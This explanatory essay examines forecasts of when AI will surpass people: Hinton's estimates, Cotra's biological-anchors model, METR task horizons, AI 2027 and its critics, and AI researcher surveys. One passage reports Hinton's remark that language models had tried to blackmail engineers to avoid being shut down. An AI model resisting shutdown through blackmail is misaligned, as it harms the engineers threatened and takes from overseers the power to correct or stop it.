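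Hinton seems to think this process has started. "AI has now reached the point where AI is designing better AI," he told reporters in September 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*. Two months later, Amar Ujala reported him as saying that AI would soon be able to write its own code and make itself smarter, which suggests he thinks at least part of the process is still to come. His timeline depends on how much AI that helps people write code speeds up research, which could be a little or a lot.

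Forecasters also disagree about growth in computing power. At Sutton's rate of doubling, the same money would buy about 10,000 times as much computing power after twenty years. Davidson's 15% in the table above also assumes rapid growth. If chips, electricity or money ran short, fewer of his "attempts" would fit into the period, and the probability would fall towards the calendar-year figure.

Splitting a question into parts can make an outcome look too unlikely. A forecaster who lists five requirements for AGI, gives each a 60% chance and multiplies them will get about 8%. Multiplying is correct only if the requirements are independent, and these are not. For instance, if AI greatly speeds up research, researchers are also more likely to find whatever method is missing.

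### The case against present methods

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus both doubt that making language models larger will be enough to surpass human intelligence. LeCun argues that a system trained mainly on text does not learn a working model of the physical world, so it cannot plan in it as people and animals do. Marcus argues that neural networks are unreliable on cases unlike their training examples and need to be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning.

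In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel restated Sutton's objection that language models cannot learn on the job, however large they become, so AI will need a new architecture that can. A new employee improves through months of small corrections, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training.

Hinton replies that language models understand what they read in much the same way as people do. In his Bristol lecture, he described a tiny language model from 1985 that learned to turn words into sets of features and to use those features to predict the next word. It stored no sentences, yet it correctly completed some it had never seen. The example counters the charge that such systems only repeat their training text, but Marcus's point is about how far beyond that text they can go, which the example does not show.

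GPT-6 Astra recently scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with only its own notes to rely on, which weakens the claim that language models cannot cope with novelty. It also suggests that notes can partly substitute for learning on the job. The result is weaker evidence against LeCun's objection, because a small rule-bound game is a poor test of understanding the physical world. How much that objection matters depends on the event being forecast, since HLMI includes manual work but "more intelligent than us" may not.

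Hinton's point about copies is another reply. A system that needs a thousand times as many examples as a person can still overtake that person if thousands of copies gather the examples and pool what they learn. This works well where examples are plentiful, but badly for rare road emergencies or scientific problems that nobody has met before.

Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) records a different reply to LeCun, in which Hinton pointed out that language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. This is better evidence about the danger of these models than about whether they can surpass people, because a system may scheme without being especially clever.

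Sutton shares the sceptics' doubts about language models and still gives even odds by 2040. A sceptic's date must therefore also depend on how long they think it will take to find a better method. His slides list four times a new approach transformed a field: language processing in about 1988, chess in 1997, Go from 2006 and image recognition in 2012. At that rate, twenty years would bring two or three more. But Sutton chose these cases because they succeeded. Each changed only one field, and nobody knows how many such changes AGI would require.

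### Deferring to other experts

A forecaster can also adopt other people's estimates. This is often sensible, because other experts may know things the forecaster does not, and averaging independent estimates tends to cancel out individual errors.

Hinton relies on other people's forecasts at least sometimes. In September 2026 he told reporters that predictions for superintelligence had fallen from perhaps 30 or 50 years to 10 or 20, and that many researchers now said "only a few years". The longer figures resemble his own earlier forecasts. He is one of the most widely quoted researchers in the field, so some people who shortened their timelines after 2023 may have done so partly because he had.

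When experts defer to one another, anyone who treats their opinions as independent counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose one researcher has a good reason to expect AGI by 2035, and nine others adopt that date because they respect her judgement. An outsider who sees ten experts agree may become very confident, although there is only one reason behind their agreement. If the first researcher becomes more confident because the other nine agree, she is counting her own evidence again.

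The effect is large even when experts defer only partly. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. The average of 100 forecasters is therefore only as accurate as that of about two independent forecasters if the correlation is 0.5, and about nine if it is 0.1.

*«Ο νονός της AI» προειδοποιεί*, a Greek report from Gazzetta.gr, suggests that Hinton revised his view after hearing Paul Christiano in Toronto. If so, a reader who reads Christiano's warning in one article and Hinton's in another has seen the same evidence twice.

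Surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues treat this as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. The methods are less independent than that suggests, since survey respondents, traders and modellers see the same new systems and read one another's forecasts. They are right to respond to real progress, but the same progress should count only once as evidence for earlier dates.

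Forecasters could limit the problem by reporting two probabilities, one based only on their own evidence and one that also takes other people's views into account. Hinton has given only one number, so anyone who averages his one half with other researchers' forecasts cannot tell how much those forecasts already influenced it.

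## What do explicit forecasting models add to a personal judgement?

Hinton's probability of one half is a single figure, so a reader who disagrees with it cannot tell which of his beliefs to dispute. A forecasting model calculates a date from stated assumptions, so anyone can change one assumption and see how far the date moves. Some models compare the computing power that companies can afford with the amount a human-level system might need. Others extend a trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

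### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra built the best-known model of computing power in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She forecast "transformative AI", meaning software with as much impact as the industrial revolution. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she defined this measurably as economic growth ten times faster than now, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. AI could become smarter than people without growth speeding up this much, for instance if laws kept it out of most businesses.

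Cotra's calculation starts with the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and OpenAI used about 10²³ of them to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. Nobody knew how many transformative AI would need, so she estimated the number from several biological comparisons, which she called anchors. One anchor is a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a human brain. Another is all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. The brain-based estimates also depend on whether the system must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years, because longer tasks take more computation to learn. Cotra weighted the anchors to produce a probability distribution over the amount of computation required.

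She then projected the "effective compute" available to the largest training run in each future year. This depends on how much companies will spend, how many FLOPs a dollar will buy, and how quickly researchers find algorithms that achieve the same result with fewer FLOPs. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the weight on requirements that companies could meet by then. For example, if they could use 10³⁰ effective FLOPs in 2035, and 30% of the weight was on requirements of that size or smaller, the model's probability of transformative AI by 2035 would be 30%.

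Cotra's median year was about 2050. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, lists it as 2052 in a comparison of timeline models. The comparison gives the model's probabilities as 8% by 2030 and 47% by 2050. The model assumes that no outside event, such as a war or a ban, halts AI research.

Other reasonable inputs give very different answers. As *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* points out, Cotra's best guess for 2036 was 18%, but her conservative inputs gave 2% and her aggressive ones 45%. That range covers the views of both a firm sceptic and someone who expects AI sooner than Hinton did in 2024. The forecaster has to choose which inputs to use, because the biology does not determine them.

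Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier, to 2040, with a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The first reason she listed was that she had changed her definition of transformative AI. She had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the automated researchers would soon build the rest. If people needed another ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI that made their research ten times faster would cut that to one. The ten-year shift in her forecast, which was based on a model of computing power, therefore came partly from the new definition.

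Cotra gave probabilities for several dates, so readers could check whether they were consistent. One commenter calculated that her figures implied a chance of almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1% a year in the 2040s, and found the drop surprisingly steep. Cotra replied that companies could not keep increasing their spending so quickly for that long, but accepted that her numbers might change if she thought about them more.

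### What went wrong with the inputs

Effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared her model's inputs with Epoch's measurements. Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to increases of 600-fold and 140,000-fold. She had predicted spending and hardware prices fairly well. Most of the error came from algorithms, which became about three times as efficient each year, while she had assumed an annual improvement of about 30%.

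Cotra had warned readers about this input, writing in the report, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a paper on image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 researchers needed 44 times less computation to match a result from 2012, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed the requirement would halve more slowly for transformative AI, about every two and a half years, because researchers can't directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Later research found faster progress on hard problems than on easy ones like that image test.

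Growth rates matter so much because the gap is so large. Astral Codex Ten puts the requirement at roughly a trillion times what companies could afford. Growth of 3.6-fold a year would close that gap in about 22 years, and 10.7-fold growth would close it in about 12. If the estimated requirement were a thousand times too low, the correct date would be only about three to five years later. The biological comparisons attracted much of the criticism, but the date depended more on the growth rate, which Cotra had barely researched.

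Crox also put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which adds the effect of AI speeding up research. The median moved from 2043 to 2030. Scott Alexander concludes on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that Cotra's original date was about twenty years too late. That is premature, because nobody yet knows when transformative AI will arrive. Alexander is also not a neutral judge, since he helped write AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Crox's comparison shows that two or three inputs were wrong, all in the direction that made the date later. It does not show that 10.7-fold growth will continue, or that a system with as much computing power as the anchors require would be transformative.

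Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra for representing important quantities such as algorithmic progress by single values instead of ranges. This would have made her model's spread of dates too narrow even if the values had been right on average. As a result, the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as many forecasters' medians in 2026.

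### Task time horizons

Forecasting models based on task length don't require an estimate of how much computing power intelligence needs. They rely on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and records or estimates how long skilled people take to do them. It then tests an AI system on the same tasks and calculates the system's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may need much less time to do them.

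The horizon has grown roughly exponentially. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives a historical doubling time of about 210 days, or seven months, and estimates 185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025. By April 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind AI 2027, were using a doubling time of four to four and a half months.

These figures allow a simple forecast. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. A work-year of 2,000 hours (40 hours a week for 50 weeks) is 125 times as long, so a model would reach it after about seven doublings. That would take 28 months, until September 2028, if the horizon doubles every four months, or 49 months, until June 2030, if it doubles every seven.

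The doubling time might also change. The table shows how long seven doublings would take if it stayed the same, or if it fell or rose by 10% after each doubling.

| First doubling takes | Same time for each doubling | Each takes 10% less time | Each takes 10% more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 28 months | 21 months | 38 months |
| 7 months | 49 months | 37 months | 66 months |

The slowest of these forecasts takes three times as long as the fastest, although both start from the same measurement.

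That measurement is also uncertain. METR regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that it has few very long tasks and has often had to estimate how long they would take a person. The best models also succeed at nearly all the tasks, so METR can hardly tell them apart. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are more than three and a half doublings apart, which changes the forecast date by about 15 months even at the faster pace.

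Success half the time is also a low standard for replacing a worker. METR also calculates an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes and the 50% horizon about an hour. If this fourfold gap persists, reaching a given task length at 80% takes two more doublings than at 50%, or another 8 to 14 months. Writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in August 2025, Greenblatt extrapolated the 80% horizon using a doubling time of 170 days. He found that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time in about four years, though he was not confident in extending the trend so far.

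The most important gap is between software tasks and all human work. A programmer can often check whether code works by running it, and AI companies can use the same checks to train their models. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) limits its claim to such tasks. Much other work, such as managing people or deciding which scientific question to pursue, has no quick test of success. The people in METR's comparison are also often new to the task. An expert who knows the project well would finish sooner, so the measured horizon would be shorter if METR used such experts. A model with a horizon of 2,000 hours might therefore transform programming without being more intelligent than people in Hinton's sense.

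### The AI 2027 model and its critics

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025, together with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. Its authors considered 2027 plausible and built the scenario around it, though none of them regarded it as the median year.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model's code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The forecasters gave about 40% of their probability to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, infinitely many fit within 45 months (4.5 ÷ 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user tested this by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds,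 which adds about 36 doublings, or more than thirteen years at a constant four and a half months each. The altered model still gave mid-2026 as the most likely date for a superhuman coder, with a median of 2035.

Titotal accepted that a curve can be useful for a few years even if it eventually breaks down, but found little reason to choose this one. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to the 11 points in METR's data at the time, and both matched the points closely. By 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

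The forecasters also had to decide what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years and Nikola Jurkovic a month and a half, a difference of more than six doublings. They preferred a second method, which started from the date when AI would match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Their write-up described fitting a curve to past scores, but Titotal found that the code did not use the curve and instead took the date from each forecaster's own estimate. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those estimates, but agreed that a widely shared graph of the forecast did not represent the model.

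In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters admitted "important limitations and a few outright errors", but they rejected most of the other criticisms and denied that the mistakes made the model bad. They argued that without a model people would have only "vibes", and that using both is better.

Some outside readers took a middle position. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praised the critique but found that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* accepted many of the technical points but still defended using imperfect models. Its author had already set the probability of the accelerating curve to almost zero when trying out the code. The forecasters' defence is reasonable when the calculation can change the answer, but it does not cover the RE-Bench curve, which had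 no effect on the simulation and gave readers the impression that the date came from data.

### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project later built a new model and began to update its forecasts every few months. The milestone is now an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

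New measurements explain part of the change. After METR revised its tasks and recent models did well on them, both forecasters shortened their estimates of the doubling time from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that decision alone brings the date forward by about six months.

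Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the horizon method had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

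That date depends heavily on the current uplift. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought its study was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4. With the other inputs unchanged, an uplift of 1.04 gives April 2030 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027. Kokotajlo's value of 2 reflects his judgement of how far to trust each source.

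The August update moved the forecast dates slightly earlier. Kokotajlo was struck that the horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, and this made him somewhat more confident. However, the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The forecasters acknowledged in a footnote that they might have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's output before setting his own uplift inputs.

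The forecasters also clarified that their forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. Earlier updates had left this vague. Some of the forecasters had already been assuming it, although their published notes implied that they allowed for slowdowns. Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 on this assumption, so any chance of a long deliberate slowdown would lower his unconditional probability.

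An automated coder is also an earlier milestone than AI that surpasses people in general. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, Lifland expected superintelligence about two years after the full automation of coding, and gave Kokotajlo's estimate as about one year. Adding these gaps to their April medians suggests superintelligence in roughly 2029 for Kokotajlo and 2032 for Lifland, at least twelve years before Hinton's 2044.

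The forecasts changed sharply again in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, all the forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather have with no human researchers than have the best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, had given even odds that this would happen before 2029.

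METR gave a rough estimate and would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. At 1.3 times, AI would be making only a modest difference to progress. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. Their new date is a serious warning from people who follow the evidence closely, but it depends heavily on one uncertain estimate that nobody has had much time to check.

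### Where judgement remains

The forecasters adjust their models' results using their own judgement. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035, but he thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. In 2025, the AI 2027 model gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for mistakes he had not found. By August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate. AI Futures Project records each forecaster's adjustments, so readers can at least see how much of a forecast comes from the model and how much from the person.

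A model also lets critics find a mistake before the forecast date arrives. Crox compared Cotra's growth rates with five years of data and identified algorithmic progress as the main error, decades before her median year. Titotal ran the AI 2027 code and found that one of its curves would reach infinity from any starting point. Both checks depended on volunteers or small groups choosing to do them. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies test forecasting models regularly, to the standard that climate and economic models face. Nobody could test Hinton's estimate of one half this way, because he has never published growth rates or thresholds that would produce it.

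## When do AI researchers expect machines to outperform people at every task?

Unlike forecasting models, which set out a few people's reasoning in detail, surveys record almost nothing about how respondents reached their answers. But they can show how much a whole field disagrees and, if repeated, how opinion has changed. The longest-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four times since 2016. In the latest round, in December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive by 2042.

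### Earlier surveys

In 1972, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers as intelligent as an adult human. Nearly all said twenty years or more, and many said fifty or more.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. About 550 people received the questions and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, using that survey's less demanding definition of HLMI. The AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their attendees are more likely than most people to think AGI is coming. Among the most-cited authors, the median date for a 50% chance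 was 2050.

Later organisers avoided this problem by inviting all researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, or a random sample of them. Baobao Zhang and colleagues did so in 2019. According to Grace and colleagues, Zhang's team invited 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 524 took part. As a group, they gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines would be able to do all or almost all the tasks that people do now. Zhang's team also resurveyed some respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey. This group's 50% date had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

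### The four rounds

AI Impacts asks about HLMI and FAOL separately, and each respondent gets a random selection of the questions. For both milestones, it tells respondents to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. The table gives the year in which the group's combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Round | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | Years ahead | FAOL |
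|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 or 2060 | 37 or 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

For the 2016 round, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the organisers contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before. In 2022 they contacted a random half of the previous year's authors at the same two conferences, because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 they invited all the authors from those conferences, three others (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the journal JMLR.

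The wider sample could have changed the result even if nobody had changed their mind, so Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with everyone else. The two groups' dates were within about three months of each other for HLMI and about six years apart for FAOL. These differences are far too small to explain the drop since 2022, which was 12 or 13 years for HLMI and 48 for FAOL.

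AI Impacts did not publish the December 2024 results until September 2026, so Sarma and colleagues were still citing 2047 as the most recent result in April 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the new round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied. They then removed 472 replies from people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

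Two figures in the table differ between sources. In announcing the 2022 results, Grace (2022) said HLMI was 37 years away, which gives 2059, the year Portfolio also uses. The later journal article by Grace and colleagues gives 2060 for the same data but repeats the figure of 37 years. It does not explain the difference, but rounding is the most likely cause, since 37.5 years from the middle of 2022 is the start of 2060. The article also gives two years for FAOL in the 2016 round, 2136 in the text and 2138 in a table. These correspond to waits of 120 and 122 years, so this is probably rounding too.

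The FAOL dates rest on far fewer answers than the HLMI dates. The FAOL question drew 97 answers in 2016, 202 in 2022 and 774 in 2023, compared with 259, 461 and 1,714 for HLMI. The FAOL date moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in 2023. Chance could account for much of the first shift, because the 2016 and 2022 samples were so small. The 2023 shift was statistically significant.

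The FAOL dates are also 56 to 104 years later than the HLMI dates. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but the wording and order of the questions probably contribute.

### From one person's answers to the group's date

Half the respondents give years for three fixed probabilities, and the other half give probabilities for three fixed periods. For HLMI the longest period is 40 years, not 50 as in the rest of the survey, because the organisers made a mistake in 2016 and kept it so that later rounds would be comparable.

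Either way, each person supplies three points, and the researchers fit a gamma distribution to them. This standard curve for waiting times starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers fix its shape, so it usually passes close to the three points but not exactly through them. It also cannot represent a belief that HLMI might never arrive, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. When respondents in 2023 wrote "never" instead of a number of years, the researchers entered 100 million years. They discarded answers in which the probability fell as the date moved later. About 200 people gave at least one such answer.

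To get the group's forecast for a year, the researchers average the respondents' probabilities for that year. Suppose there are only three respondents, whose curves have the same general shape but reach 50% after 10, 25 and 100 years.

| Years ahead | Expects 10 years | Expects 25 years | Expects 100 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 15% | 1% | 22% |
| 25 | 92% | 50% | 7% | 50% |
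| 50 | Almost 100% | 85% | 21% | 68% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 50% | 83% |

The average reaches 10% after six years, almost entirely because of the first respondent. It reaches 50% after about 25 years, but takes about 145 years to reach 90% because of the third respondent. So the early part of a group's curve depends mostly on the people who expect AI soonest, and the late part on those who expect it latest.

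The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 in the 2023 survey is also an average. It could mean that nearly everyone gave it about 10%, or that one person in ten was almost certain and the rest thought it impossible. The actual spread of answers lies somewhere between these extremes, but the average alone doesn't show where.

The year when the combined forecast reaches 50% can also differ from the median respondent's answer. In the 2016 round, the median answer to the FAOL question was a 50% chance within 100 years, or by 2116, while the combined curve reaches 50% in 2138.

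### The condition on every HLMI date

Every HLMI date from the 2016 to 2023 surveys assumes that science continues without major disruption, because Grace and colleagues kept the questions almost unchanged. The December 2024 date presumably does too. The researchers' date of 2042 therefore assumes that no great war, economic collapse or similar disaster holds science back. Their unconditional date would be later, but it cannot be calculated because the survey has no question about how likely such a disruption is.

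People often leave out the condition when they quote the result. Portfolio, for example, gives 2042 as the date with a 50% chance of HLMI without mentioning it. The abstract of the article on the 2023 round does include "if science continues undisrupted" for HLMI. The FAOL question has no such instruction, so respondents were free to allow for wars and depressions.

It is also unclear whether a deliberate slowdown would count as a disruption. A law that stopped companies from training larger models might delay HLMI by years while leaving most of science alone, and some researchers would call such a law positive. Respondents who expect governments to slow AI down may therefore differ on whether to include that delay in their HLMI dates. This ambiguity matters more now than it did in 2016. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports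 a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In December 2024, when AI Impacts asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34% chose slower than the current pace and 34% chose faster. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so they do not show that opinion has shifted.

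### The spread between individuals

AI Impacts said of the 2023 survey that "individuals disagreed a lot." Grace and colleagues plotted a random selection of the individual curves behind the average, but did not publish figures for the range. They also warned that the shaded band around the average shows how precisely the survey measured average opinion. The band is narrower for 2023 than for 2022 because about four times as many people took part; respondents' views had not moved closer together.

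Part of the disagreement is regional. In 2016, respondents from Asia gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while those from North America gave the same chance within 74 years. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The regional difference was statistically significant in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, but none of them explains why it exists. Experience seems to matter much less. The 2023 dates did not differ significantly by how long respondents had worked in their field or how often other researchers had cited them.

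Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far their view on the timing of HLMI differed from a typical AI researcher's. Only 10% said "a lot", while 44% said "not much". Given how widely the survey's answers varied, the two groups can't both be right about what is typical.

As a check on the direct answers, the survey also asked respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. Someone who had seen a quarter of the distance covered in five years would, at a constant pace, expect the whole distance to take twenty. The median of these projections in 2023 was 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The formula in the article gives the total time since the respondent started, so if the researchers did not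 subtract the years already worked, the time remaining was shorter still. Most respondents also thought that progress had sped up during their careers, which would shorten it further. However, human-level performance in most specialities is easier to reach than HLMI, because a few unsolved areas would be enough to prevent machines from doing every task.

### From 45 years ahead to 18

Between 2016 and 2024, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18. Of that 27-year drop, 8 years are due to the passage of time, and the other 19 are due to the forecast date moving from 2061 to 2042.

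Opinion has probably shifted by more than 19 years. In 2016 the group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. By the end of 2024 that period had nearly passed without HLMI, so a group that had learned nothing else would have moved its median a few years past 2061.

The expected date for HLMI changed very unevenly. It moved only a year or two earlier between 2016 and 2022, and the 2060 date that Zhang's respondents gave in 2019 is consistent with that small change. In the fourteen months from the summer of 2022 to October 2023, it moved 12 or 13 years earlier, depending on which 2022 figure one uses, which was about two thirds of the whole revision. It moved another five years earlier over the next fourteen months, to December 2024.

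The drop in 2023 was too large to be sampling error. Grace and colleagues compared the two rounds using respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. After they trimmed the most extreme answers, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was about 12.5 years shorter in 2023 (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). The wait for HLMI fell by about 35%, from 37 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell by almost exactly the same proportion, from 142 years to 93.

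OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two rounds, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Seeing better systems may not fully explain why researchers changed their forecasts, because their forecasts for specific tasks, such as writing a bestselling novel or assembling a Lego set from the instructions, moved much less. For the 32 tasks in both rounds, the date came forward by one year on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these dates were less than ten years away, so they could not have come forward by thirteen years, as the date for machines outperforming people at every task did.

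Publicity may account for some of this shift. By October 2023, respondents had seen months of news about AI, including two widely signed open letters on its dangers and Hinton's departure from Google. Some may have shortened their timelines because respected colleagues had. The survey has no question about why respondents hold their views, and it drew a new sample each time, so its results cannot separate these influences from the effect of seeing what AI systems could do.

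The group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 in the first round, by 2029 in the second and by 2027 in the third. Between 2016 and 2023, the 10% date therefore moved two years later, while the 50% date moved 14 years earlier. Researchers already thought very early arrival was possible before ChatGPT, but by 2023 many more of them expected HLMI by the middle of the century.

Respondents to the latest round had seen no AI systems released after December 2024. METR's 50% time horizon for the best systems was less than an hour then, and at least 16 hours by May 2026. If AI Impacts asked researchers today, they might well give an earlier date than 2042, but how much earlier is a guess.

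### Who did not answer

About 85% of the people invited in 2023 did not take part, and about 90% did not in 2024. Low response rates are normal for large surveys of experts. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a response rate of about 10% for a survey with more than 20,000 invitations. A low rate distorts the result only if respondents and non-respondents hold different opinions, but when the rate is this low, a modest difference is enough. Suppose respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047 and the 85% who did not take part would have given it 40%. The average for everyone invited would then be 41.5%.

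The organisers took several precautions in 2023. They first ran a small trial, offering some people $50 and others nothing. The paid group responded much more often, so the organisers offered everyone the money, hoping to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, but it linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers, so anyone curious could find out what the survey was likely to ask.

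Afterwards they looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with the dates people gave for HLMI, so correcting for them would change little. Asia is the exception, but since about 39% of those who answered the HLMI question had studied there, correcting for the missing Asian respondents would make the group's date earlier by roughly a year at most.

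These checks cover only publicly available information, so they cannot show whether, among people of the same age, sex, country and employer, those who already took powerful AI seriously were more likely to answer. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who were unconcerned about the risks might never have opened the survey. The objection also applies to estimates of dates, because someone who considers HLMI a fantasy has little reason to spend fifteen minutes estimating when it will arrive.

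Grace and colleagues reply that only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would come, and only 10.3% about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those figures rule out a survey made up mainly of enthusiasts and campaigners. But "a great deal" was the top answer on the scale, and the counts in the article's appendix are less reassuring. They show that 1,113 respondents had thought either "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects, while 621 had thought "a little" or "very little". Without the same counts for people who did not respond, nobody can tell whether respondents had thought about the subject more than AI researchers in general.

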